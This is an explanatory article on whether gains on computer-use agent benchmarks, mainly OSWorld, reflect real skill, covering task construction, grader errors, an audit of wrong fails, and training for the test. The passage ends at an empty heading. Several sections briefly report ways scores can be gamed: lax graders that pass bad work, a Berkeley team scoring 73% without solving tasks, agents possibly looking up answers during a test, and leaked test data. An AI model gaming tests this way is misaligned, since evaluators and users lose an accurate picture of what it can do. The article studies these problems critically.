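# Do gains on computer-use benchmarks carry over to real tasks, to what users mean, and to differently worded requests?

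## What computer-use agents do, and what is inferred from their scores

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software much as a person would, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. The windows, buttons and menus they work with make up a program's graphical interface, as opposed to a terminal, where the user types commands. An agent that can handle graphical interfaces can in principle use any program a person can, including an old expenses portal that has no way for other software to connect to it.

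Several large companies now offer such agents. OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that in June 2026 Google built the same ability into its general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, after previously keeping it in a separate model. Developers compare their agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. On OSWorld, the most cited benchmark for desktop work, the best score rose from about 12% in 2024 to above 80% by the middle of 2026. Concluding from these scores that people can now hand over their computer chores, as many readers do, requires several further assumptions, each of which could be false.

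### One task from start to finish

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a typical task in its review of the OSWorld benchmark. A presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress, a free slide program, and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

The AI model in a computer-use agent takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot operate the computer directly, so the software around it, called the harness, takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the instruction, and carries out the action the model writes back. Some harnesses also send an accessibility tree, a structured text description of what is on the screen, and some supply extra tools, such as a way to run code.

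In the slide task, the first screenshot shows the open presentation with a column of small slide previews at the side. The model might output a command to scroll to the end of that column. The harness scrolls and sends a new screenshot, as it does after every action. The model then clicks the second-to-last preview by giving its coordinates, Shift-clicks the last one, and presses Ctrl+C and Ctrl+V. When a screenshot shows the two copies in place, the model reports that the task is finished.

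*OSWORLD*, the 2024 paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, describes this loop mathematically. At step *t*, the machine is in state *s*ₜ and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ. The agent then issues an action *a*ₜ, which moves the machine to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and produces a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The state covers everything on the machine, while the observation covers only what the screenshot or the accessibility tree reveals. For example, an agent may see a correct presentation on the screen while the file on the disk is still the old one because nobody has saved it. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments.

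A run is one such attempt, from the instruction to the final state of the machine. A grader, which can be a person, an AI model or a script, then decides whether the run completed the task. OSWorld uses scripts that check only the final state, not how the agent reached it. The success rate is the share of runs that the grader passes in full, so a run that duplicates only one of the two slides counts as a failure. Some newer benchmarks also report a partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent meets, so an agent can have a high partial score and still finish few tasks.

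### How the scores rose

The agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 completed between 0.99% and 12.24% of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Human testers completed 72.36%, according to the official *OSWorld* page of XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark. The testers were college students, and Epoch AI notes that the median task took them two minutes.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab revised OSWorld and called the new version OSWorld-Verified. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work on more than 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and scripts that rejected correct answers. Most scores published since then are for the revised version, although many people still call it OSWorld.

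The sequence below combines earlier announcements with three sources for later results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results workbook as of 7 August 2026. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), a third-party tracker updated on 11 October, also includes scores that companies reported themselves. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives a figure for June.

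| Date | System | Success rate | Version of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best agent at release | 12.24% | Original OSWorld | Xie and colleagues |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (Operator) | 38.1% | Original OSWorld | XLANG Lab |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | OSWorld-Verified | Yutori |
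| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | OSWorld-Verified | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified | Yutori |
| October 2026 (listing) | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1%, self-reported | OSWorld-Verified | Steel.dev |

The highest entry in the official workbook, a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored higher still, reaching 90.2% in July 2026. It combines models in a larger framework and can write code as well as click, unlike Fable 5, which worked only through the graphical interface.

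The differences between scores in the table reflect several things besides progress in the models, including the step limit. The workbook has three results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the same day in October 2025: 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 2024 agents had 15 steps, and Fable 5 had 100. Even with 15 steps, Sonnet 4.5 scored about three and a half times as high as the best agent of 2024, so the higher step limit explains only part of the rise.

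Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% in the official workbook. Anthropic, its developer, reports 78.5% with the same step limit but its own revised harness, according to Steel.dev. A six-point gap between two companies' scores may therefore not reflect any difference between their models.

Small gaps between scores mean even less, because a model's score varies from run to run. Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run through the tasks, while Anthropic's own average over five runs is 85.0%. For Holo3, a smaller model from H Company, the workbook records a standard deviation of 2.2 points over only two runs. These scores don't show whether Qwen3.8-Max or Fable 5 is the better agent.

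Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later score of 89.3% for that model on "OSWorld 2.1 (offline set, partial)", but this does not continue the series because it is a partial score on a successor test with different tasks. Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of much longer workflows, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. The most recent scores comparable to the 12.24% from 2024, with the cautions above, are those in the table.

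### From a higher score to a dependable assistant

Benchmark scores are easily mistaken for measures of dependability. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified. *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an article in the Italian technology publication Digitalic, compared this with the human score of 72.4% and concluded that, for the first time in history, a machine was completing everyday computer tasks more reliably than an expert operator. The article mentions several limits of the benchmark, but the evidence does not support its headline claim. The human testers were students, and they worked on the original tasks, before the revision. TheAGI Company had already reported 76.26% for its own agent in October 2025. Most importantly, a success rate over a few hundred different tasks does not measure how dependably a person or machine does any given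 task.

A reader has to accept six premises to conclude from a higher score that people can rely on these agents more than before. The slide task alone shows how each premise could fail while the other five hold.

1. The marks are right. Suppose the grader only counts slides. An agent that adds two blank ones then passes. Its behaviour in an office may match its behaviour in the test exactly, but it is worse at the job than its score implies.

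2. The skill is not confined to the test. A developer might train an agent on thousands of practice tasks built to resemble OSWorld's, in the same handful of programs. The agent duplicates slides in Impress without fail and gets lost in the presentation program that the user's employer has bought.

3. Success repeats. Two agents can each score 80% in quite different ways. One always completes the same four tasks in five and always fails the rest. The other has an 80% chance on every task, whichever it is. If a user gives the second agent the same chore five weeks running, the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The first agent's user can learn which chores to hand over; the second agent's user has to check every result.

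4. Success survives longer work and changed screens. Imagine an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a slip. It finishes a ten-step task about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) and a 300-step task about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A software update that moves a button can do similar damage to an agent that has learned where the button was and not what it looks like.

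5. The agent acts on what the user means. "Make a duplicate of the last two slides" leaves open where the copies should go. A user who is drafting an alternative ending wants both copies together after the final slide. The agent puts each copy directly behind its original. Every click landed where the agent aimed it, and the user still has to redo the work.

6. It does so however the request is worded. Another user types "The last two slides should each be in there twice", and the agent answers with advice on how to duplicate a slide. Given the wording in the test, it would have done the job.

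If one premise fails, the agent may still be useful, but its score no longer supports the claim that people can depend on it. How firmly each premise must hold depends on the work. Someone who checks every presentation before sending it can tolerate an agent that fails one time in five, because a failure wastes only a little time, but that failure rate is too high for someone who lets an agent file invoices overnight.

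Each premise can also be partly true, because the question is about a gain. Suppose that while OSWorld scores went from 12% to 86%, success on people's own chores went from 10% to 30%. The agents would have improved on those chores, but by far less than on OSWorld. Transfer is the researchers' term for the extent to which a gain measured on one set of tasks also appears on tasks outside that set. The second and fourth premises are both claims about transfer, the second to other tasks and programs, the fourth to longer tasks and altered screens. Measuring transfer requires results on both sets of tasks from at least two agents, or two versions of one agent. A single low score on a hard new test shows that the test is hard, but not how much of an earlier gain carried over.

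Reliability, the subject of the third premise, means succeeding every time the same task is repeated with the same request and starting screen. Published averages are a poor guide to it. Anthropic's 85.0% for Fable 5 is an average of five passes, which makes it a steadier estimate of the success rate than one pass would give. But the average would be 85.0% whether the agent failed the same 15% of tasks each time or a different 15% each time.

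The fifth premise concerns intent understanding, which is how well an agent does what the user wants when the wording of the request does not settle it. Such requests are underspecified, meaning that they omit something the agent needs to know or state it ambiguously. The slide request is a mild case. To test intent understanding, testers must know from a source other than the request what the user wanted, and must decide whether asking the user a question counts for or against the agent.

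Wording consistency is a separate matter, though people easily confuse the two. A rewording changes how a request is phrased but keeps every requirement the same. "Duplicate the final two slides" is a rewording of the original instruction, but "Duplicate the final slides" is a less specific request because it drops the number. An agent is consistent to the extent that it gives equivalent results across rewordings, allowing for the variation that appears when the same wording is repeated. If an agent fails two runs in ten on the original wording, a failure on a new wording may be part of that normal variation, and a tester who runs each version once cannot tell whether the rewording caused it. An agent can also be consistent without understanding the request, for example by putting the copies in the wrong place under every phrasing.

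## How benchmark tasks are built and marked

The first premise was that the marks are right, which depends on decisions the benchmark's builders make before an agent starts work. They have to find tasks, prepare a computer for each one, write the instruction, choose which actions to allow and write a grader. OSWorld is a good example because its builders have published the setup and grading script for every task.

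### How an OSWorld task comes about

Nine computer science students who co-wrote the OSWorld paper built the benchmark's 369 tasks. According to Xie and colleagues, the work took about 1,800 hours over more than three months. The students searched official manuals, video tutorials, how-to sites and forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow for problems people really have with their computers, and used view counts and votes to choose popular and helpful examples. They found few examples that involved several programs at once, so they put together many of those tasks themselves. They also took 84 tasks from older benchmarks.

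One of these 84 tasks asks for a summary of a spreadsheet, DemographicProfile.xlsx, on a new sheet. The user wants a heading at the top in bold white letters on blue, across three merged cells. Below it should be three pivot tables, which are summary tables that the program computes from a longer list. They should show percentages for sex, civil status and highest level of education, with a blank line between tables.

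Next, the task builders prepare the starting state. OSWorld tasks run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the Linux operating system Ubuntu. Testers can return it to a saved condition, called a snapshot, before every run, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no damage to the real computer. Xie and colleagues observed that people often need help partway through their work, so they tried to start tasks there too, with files in place and programs open. In the spreadsheet task, the setup script restores the snapshot, downloads the file and opens it. A setup took about an hour to write.

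The students then wrote the instructions from their source material, and two other members of the team checked each task for feasibility, ambiguity and faithfulness to the source. Some instructions keep the tone of a forum post. In one, a user who has closed a panel in the slide program writes "idk how to get it back". The spreadsheet instruction is much more exact and includes the numerical code for the shade of blue. That makes the result easier to mark, but few people would put a colour code in a request to an assistant.

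Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because a user on a forum asked about a feature that no longer exists or never did. The only correct response is to declare the task impossible. These tasks usefully test whether an agent recognises when it cannot do something, but an agent that gave up immediately on every task would score 8.1%. The best agent in the paper's own experiments scored 12.24%.

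An OSWorld agent can do anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. It writes each action as a line of Python code, such as `click(300, 540)`, and can put actions inside a loop. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier web benchmarks, where agents chose from a limited list of browser actions and could not, for example, right-click or hold down Ctrl while clicking. This freedom also lets an agent open a terminal and type commands instead of clicking through menus, which OSWorld doesn't penalise.

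The last part is the grader, which in OSWorld consists of a function that fetches something from the machine, such as a file or a setting, and a function that checks it. In the spreadsheet task, the grading script first brings the spreadsheet window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that did not save can still pass. It then compares the file with a correct reference file. The pivot tables must have the same fields as those in the reference, and the first cell must contain the right words in bold white on a blue background.

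The rules in this grader do not mention the merged cells or the blank lines, so an agent could ignore both requirements and pass. It could also pass without saving the file, although nobody would press Ctrl+S for it when it works for a real user. The grader does check most of the work, but these gaps show how marking can leave out some of the requirements in a task's instruction.

OSWorld has 134 different checking functions, while Xie and colleagues counted five in WebArena and seven in WorkArena, two benchmarks for web tasks. Each function took about two hours to write and examine. Where the right answer changes over time, such as the number of citations of someone's paper, the function looks up the current value when it marks the run. Two authors who had not worked on a task then tried to complete it, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Even so, Xie and colleagues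 acknowledge that further work could reduce the number of wrong passes and wrong fails.

### Desktops, copied websites and live websites

Benchmark builders want tasks that resemble real work, and they want every agent to face the same test. It is difficult to do both, and five well-known benchmarks reflect different compromises.

| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Tasks | Grading | Main cost |
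|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | A virtual Ubuntu desktop | 369 | Scripts inspect files, settings and program state | A separate setup and grader for almost every task |
| WebArena | Websites that testers host themselves | 812 | Scripts check answers, web addresses and page contents | Hosting, and shortcuts that real sites do not offer |
| REAL | Replicas of 11 well-known sites | 112 | Scripts compare stored data; an AI model judges written answers | No logins, CAPTCHAs or changing content |
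| WorkArena | ServiceNow, a business program | 33 tasks in 19,912 variants | Scripts check the program's records | One company's software, and very simple tasks |
| Odysseys | The live web | 200 long tasks | Graders use several criteria per task | Sites change between runs |

OSWorld uses Ubuntu mainly for legal and practical reasons. Windows ran on 69.5% of desktop computers in 2023 and Linux on 3.1%, but testers would need licences for Windows and Microsoft Office, and they may not install macOS on computers that Apple did not make. The tasks therefore use free programs such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Epoch AI suspects that the choice of Ubuntu is not a big problem, because large developers probably train their models on all the major systems. It thinks OSWorld scores may, if anything, understate what agents can do in more popular programs.

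*WebArena* (2023) introduced a way to keep websites from changing during the test. It uses its own sites, built with the open-source software behind many real ones and filled with data from real sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them as an online shop, a forum, a code-sharing site, a system for managing web content and a map. In one task, the agent has to find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a route between them and write the route into a file on the code-sharing site. The agent doesn't face CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

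WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many of them differ only in details such as a name or a date. They are also fairly easy for people. Xie and colleagues gave 100 of them to student testers, who solved 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for OSWorld's tasks. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores such as collecting large amounts of information, reuses WebArena's sites because product lists and review counts on live websites change too often for reliable marking.

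*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) criticises WebArena because testers have to run the sites on their own servers, some tasks have artificial or ambiguous goals, and agents can exploit shortcuts that would not exist on a real site. It instead provides publicly hosted replicas of well-known sites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and LinkedIn. In one task, the agent has to book a stay for given dates at the last place in London where the user stayed, and send the landlord a message about it.

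On these replicas, prices, stock and the date never change. The user is already logged in, and the builders deliberately left out CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. Testers can also switch on slow connections or errors, which they cannot do on a real company's site. These controlled conditions make comparisons between agents much fairer. But booking a room on the Airbnb replica does not show that an agent could log in, or cope if someone else booked the room first.

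REAL has two kinds of grader. If the task is to change something, a script compares the site's stored data before and after the run. If the task is to find information, an AI model judges the answer against a list of criteria. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how reliable web agents are, used the model judge for all 112 tasks because it was more accurate than the script. So scripts can misjudge runs even on sites that the builders control completely.

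In the first tests on REAL, the best model completed 41% of the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* page now lists 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 233 items rather than the original 112 tasks. Because the test changed, the two scores are not directly comparable, and OSWorld has the same problem.

*WorkArena* (2024) tests agents in remotely hosted copies of ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle things like support requests and equipment orders. For example, an IT employee preparing for new colleagues would filter a list of requests, fill in forms to create user profiles and order laptops from a catalogue. ServiceNow records every order, so a script can check it precisely. According to the description of the benchmark in *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), an order passes only if it contains the right item with the right specifications.

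WorkArena is much smaller than its 19,912 variants make it look, because they come from only 33 tasks, 12 of which involve filtering or sorting lists. *WorkArena++* (2024), a harder successor, describes the original tasks as trivial for humans. Their simplicity is partly why they are easy to mark, since each task usually has one right result, which is in the database.

Live websites are the most realistic option and the hardest to control. *Odysseys* (2026) has 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing sessions, such as planning a trip with several services. A single pass or fail gives little information about tasks this long, so they have an average of 6.1 separate criteria each. Because live sites change, two agents tested a month apart may see different prices, pages and obstacles. Garg and colleagues add that an agent on a live site might spend real money, and that testers cannot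 make a product sold out to see how the agent reacts.

### What is in OSWorld's tasks

Most claims about progress are based on OSWorld, so it matters what its tasks require. Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks that testers normally use, in a version from after the July 2025 revision. One author classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of their percentages are based on how often the two agreed, so the figures are informed estimates.

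Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which Abhyankar and colleagues counted the minimum number of clicks, text entries and keyboard commands each task needs. The median was six. A typical task is to fill the background of a picture with green while leaving the object in front unchanged. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. A score of 86% therefore mostly reflects performance on work that takes a person a few minutes.

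About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one of them, the user wants to close a frozen program from the command line. Another 30% or so are meant to be done through the graphical interface, but the agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. For example, one task is to fill all the blank cells in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can check the screen to see which file is open and then change the file with a few lines of Python.

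Agents can run code without a special tool for it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install packages for editing spreadsheets by script even though its harness had no such tool. A leaderboard label such as "graphical interface only" may therefore describe the tools in the harness, while the agent still does part of the work in a terminal. Agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard at the time of the review.

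If someone just wants blank cells filled, it doesn't matter how the agent does it. But scripting is little help with an old expenses portal that can only be operated through its buttons, so someone with that kind of work gains nothing when better scripting raises the score. Scripting can't fully explain the high scores of 2026, though, which also require considerable skill with graphical interfaces. Even if an agent did all of the roughly 45% of tasks that need little or no clicking, it would still have to complete about three-quarters of the others to reach 86% overall.

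Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some graders are too strict. In one task, the user wants to see rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The instruction doesn't mention a time of day, but the grader requires noon on both dates, so an agent that finds the right cars for a morning pickup would fail.

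Other graders are too lax. In one task, a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big to click on and wants to zoom out a little. The sheet is at 260%, and the grader only checks that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

In other cases the reference answer is wrong, or the instruction is a question such as "What should I do?", and a person asking it might reasonably expect advice instead of action. Many more instructions are ambiguous but aren't errors.

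A grader that is too strict lowers the score, and one that is too lax raises it. Epoch AI gives no breakdown of the 10%, so readers can't correct a score by simply adding or subtracting these errors. The errors matter most near the top of the scale. An agent that scores 86% has failed only 14% of the tasks, and faulty tasks could account for a good part of those failures. If another agent scores 88%, it may be better at using computers, or it may have guessed better what a faulty grader would accept.

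About 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet, even though the desktop itself is a controlled copy. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so the task becomes impossible to pass once TripAdvisor rearranges the page. An agent's score can therefore drop even if the agent has not changed.

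The July 2025 revision also changed most of the instructions and graders, and the builders had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Each correction makes the marks more accurate, but if it makes an impossible task possible, agents will score higher without having improved. The OSWorld team asks developers to compare new results with its updated ones. This is sensible, because a comparison is fair only if the older agents have taken the corrected test too.

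The number of tasks can vary between test runs. Eight of the 369 tasks use Google Drive and often fail to start properly because of network problems. Xie and colleagues allow testers either to repair these tasks by hand or to leave them out. An agent that passes 310 of the other 361 tasks would score 85.9% if the tester left out the Google Drive tasks, but 84.0% if the tester included them and they failed to start. That difference of almost two points is about as large as some of the gaps between leading agents.

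None of this fully explains the rise in scores. Top scores on the revised version alone rose by about 25 points in a year, and corrections to another tenth of the instructions could account for only part of that. When the best scores were almost 70%, Epoch AI also concluded that much of the progress reflected better computer use.

### An audit of 150 failures

Reading a task can show that its grader might make mistakes, but not how often it does. In July 2026, for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 150 published runs marked as fails on five benchmarks and checked whether the agent had really failed. Of these runs, 57 came from three agents' results on OSWorld-Verified, and the other 93 came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agents' runs from 2025.

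Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They sorted each run into one of four groups: a genuine failure, a success that the grader had wrongly rejected, a broken task that no agent could have completed, or unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. Dong and colleagues kept the label when the two human groups agreed and used a majority vote when they didn't. For the 46 runs that the human groups did not review, they used the label the two models had agreed on.

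They concluded that 23 of the 150 fail grades (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was broken. Another five grades were unclear.

| Benchmark | Fails examined | Successes wrongly rejected | Broken tasks | Share of wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
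| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The differences fit the benchmarks' designs. WebArena's graders often compare text, and they rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web. Its graders wrongly rejected nothing in this sample, but five tasks had stopped working. On one of them, the agent met an error in one search engine and then a CAPTCHA in another. OSWorld had both problems. Its scripts missed valid alternative solutions, and one task, to find the battery percentage, was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery information.

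WorkArena did best, as might be expected, since its graders can read the result from a database. But 24 runs are too few to show that its graders are faultless. Even if 10% of its fails were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no wrong fails about 8% of the time. In OSWorld, ten of 57 fails were wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%.

Reviewers also disagree about which fails are wrong. On the 104 runs that all of them labelled, one of the AI models judged 7.7% of the fails to be wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% to be wrong. These were mostly difficult cases, so reviewers would differ less on ordinary ones. The two AI models found 14 and 10 wrongly rejected successes when they had screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

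Dong and colleagues also looked for the cause of each of the 122 genuine failures. The largest group, at 39.3%, consisted of failures to check results or react to them. In most of these, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times in WorkArena while the screen continued to show "No Results". Planning errors, such as ignoring part of the instruction or repeatedly returning to a plan that did not work, made up 35.2%. Only 13.9% of the failures came from problems such as clicking in the wrong place or using a tool incorrectly.

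An agent that can't tell when nothing has happened will have trouble in any program, not only those on the test. The percentages are rough, however, because the two AI models agreed only moderately on causes. The web runs also came from agents of 2025 or earlier, so the mix of causes may differ for agents of late 2026.

### What wrong marks do to a score

The audit supports at most a rough correction to current scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so it failed 16.5% of the tasks. If 17.5% of those fails were wrong, the correction would be 0.165 × 0.175, or about 2.9 percentage points, which would raise the score to 86.4%. The plausible range for the error rate gives a correction of 1.6 to 4.9 points. The correction would be slightly smaller if it counted only wrongly rejected successes and left out broken tasks, since nobody knows whether the agent would have completed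 those tasks had they worked.

But the 17.5% comes from three agents, and the rate may differ for a stronger one. Suppose OSWorld's graders wrongly fail three runs in every hundred, whichever agent they mark. Those three would be 5% of the 60 fails of an agent that scores 40%, and 18% of the 16.5 fails of an agent that scores 83.5%. In practice the difference could be even larger, because a weak agent seldom produces a correct result for a strict grader to reject. But the strong agent's rate could be lower if the builders have since repaired some of the graders, or if strong agents have learned to deliver results in the form the graders expect.

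A bigger problem is that Dong and colleagues looked only at fails. They did not examine a single pass, and they say that such an audit remains to be done. Wrong passes push the correction the other way. If *s* is the reported success rate, *f* the share of fails that are wrong and *p* the share of passes that are wrong, then the corrected success rate is

*s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

The 86.4% above is based on the assumption that *p* is zero. The zoom task and the spreadsheet task with its unmerged cells give reason to doubt this, because both graders would accept work that a user might have to redo. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also scored 73% on OSWorld without solving the tasks, which is evidence that its graders can go wrong on a large scale. This result does not show that ordinary agents get their scores this way, and it does not estimate *p* for any of them.

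The higher an agent's score, the more *p* matters. At 83.5% there are about five passes for every fail, so a 1% error rate among passes shifts the estimated success rate about as much as a 5% error rate among fails, in the opposite direction. If 3.5% of Opus 4.8's passes were wrong, that would cancel the correction of 2.9 points. If 10% were wrong, its actual success rate would be about 78%.

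## How much of a high score comes from training for the test

A correctly marked score can still overstate how well an agent will do elsewhere, which was the concern behind the second premise. Developers do train their agents on tasks made for that purpose, but "training for the test" can mean several different things. Some of them would discredit a high score, while others are normal parts of building a good agent.

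### Four ways to raise a score

The most serious problem is leakage, where the test's own tasks or answers end up in the training data. OSWorld is exposed to it because anyone can download its tasks, its graders and many of the correct result files. A developer may train on them deliberately, or by accident when they are collected along with other web pages. Dong and colleagues add that an agent with internet access may look up an answer during the test, and that a developer may train on recordings of old test runs. Epoch AI rated OSWorld's contamination risk as medium and knew of no agent that had fetched OSWorld's answers online. Even accidental leakage undermines a score that a developer presents as evidence of general skill.

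Training an agent on tasks similar to the test's is normal. Agents learn to use computers largely by trying, and a developer who wants an agent to be good at spreadsheets will give it spreadsheet tasks. But the more closely the practice tasks copy the test's programs, phrasing and grading scripts, the less reliably the score predicts how well the agent will do other work.

Developers also tune the harness, including how many past screenshots the model sees, how the standing instructions are worded and which tools are available. Every agent needs a harness, so some tuning is unavoidable, and users who get the same harness benefit from it. Tuning becomes a fault if a developer does it by trial and error on the test tasks, or compares a carefully tuned agent with rivals in a standard harness and credits the difference to the model.

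Finally, a harness can include recipes, ready-made instructions for particular tasks, such as adding a reminder with a typed command. Commercial products include recipes because they work. But a developer who wrote recipes for the test's tasks and then presented the score as if the agent had worked out the solutions itself would be misleading people.

### What developers disclose

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, describes in detail how a leading agent learned. The agent, also called Qwen-CUA, works only with screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified.

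The two teams made about 40,000 practice tasks, each with the same parts as an OSWorld task, including a script that grades the result. Some tasks run on mock web services that imitate the navigation of widely used products but let the trainers set and read the stored data. The rest use real desktop programs, from office software to scientific and engineering tools, filled with realistic files. The teams also recorded people doing longer jobs, including some in the 3D program Blender.

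The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted tasks repeatedly and shifted towards the behaviour that had scored well. The teams first gave the current model eight attempts at each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved sometimes but not always. A full run of this stage had 1,000 updates of up to 2,048 attempts each, for a total of up to about two million. Between training runs, the teams looked for kinds of software where the model was weak and collected more data for them.

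Most of this is ordinary practice, and much of it is what a user would want. But some practice tasks follow the format of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark the paper reports results on, where a simulated user answers the agent's questions. XLANG Lab helped build both the agent and OSWorld, which it maintains. Neither fact is evidence that test tasks leaked into training, but both make it more important to know how the teams kept practice and test tasks apart. The paper's sections on training data don't list the programs used or describe a check for practice tasks that duplicate test tasks, so an outsider can't judge how close the 40,000 practice tasks come to OSWorld's.

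The paper shows how closely a score depends on the harness. MyPCBench tests agents on a computer containing the files and accounts of one invented user. When the teams added a command-line tool to the harness, Qwen-CUA needed fewer turns, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. The share completed by Qwen3.7, an older general model, fell from 51.6% to 41.8%. The teams attribute these drops to the models not having fully learned when to click and when to type commands.

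Some academic papers are more explicit about separating training tasks from test tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports always testing on OSWorld tasks that were not used to generate training data. This rules out the simplest kind of leakage, but the training and test tasks still share programs and a grading style. *ComputerSD* (2026) describes training directly on OSWorld-Verified while holding back whole categories of tasks for a separate test. This is legitimate as long as readers look at the score for the held-back categories.

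Much less is certain about the leading closed models. Epoch AI only suspects that their developers train on all the major operating systems.

### What would prove the charge

A description of the training can show that a developer had the opportunity to train for the test, but not how many points that added. To measure that, a tester needs the same agent's scores before and after training, on both the public test and unseen tasks of the same difficulty. The amount by which the gain on the public test exceeds the gain on the unseen tasks is the part that came from training for the test.

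Suppose the earlier version of an agent scores 40% on both sets. After training, it scores 80% on the public test and 65% on the unseen tasks. The public score has risen by 40 points and the unseen score by 25. If *P* stands for the public score and *U* for the unseen one, the share of the gain that transfers is

(*U*₁ − *U*₀) / (*P*₁ − *P*₀) = (65 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.625.

So 25 of the 40 points transfer, and the other 15 are specific to the test. The agent is still much better than before, but someone who saw only the public score would overestimate the improvement. If the unseen score had also reached 80%, the charge that some of the gain was specific to the test would be false, no matter how closely the practice tasks resembled the test.

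The difficult part is matching the public and unseen tasks for difficulty. It would be safer to match them by how well people do, or by the scores of several agents older than the public test, than by the earlier agent's scores. That agent may already have trained for the public test, in which case equal scores would mean that the unseen tasks are easier. The harness, step limit and strictness of grading must also be the same for both sets.

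The test also needs many tasks. With 361 in each set, the standard error of the 15-point difference is about five points, if the two sets are treated as independent samples. A 15-point difference would therefore be hard to explain by chance, but a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear result would not show whether the extra points came from leaked answers, similar practice tasks or a tuned harness.

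During the final stage of training in *Qwen-CUA*, the score on practice tasks rose from about 0.49 to 0.64, while the score on tasks held back from training rose from 0.734 to 0.770 at its peak. The ratio of these gains is not an estimate of transfer, because the two sets of tasks were not matched in difficulty. The practice tasks were ones that the model sometimes failed, and an agent that starts at 0.734 has less room to improve. The gain on practice tasks is also measured from a dip early in the run.

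A low score on a harder test doesn't show whether gains carried over unless we also know how the earlier version would have scored. Suppose the agent with 80% on the public test scores 30% on a new set of much longer tasks. If the earlier version would have scored 5% on those tasks, the agent has gained 25 points on work it never practised, but if it would also have scored 30%, nothing has carried over. Qwen-CUA, for example, completes only 18.5% of OSWorld 2.0, but Qwen3.7 completed 2.5%.

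### Retests on other tasks

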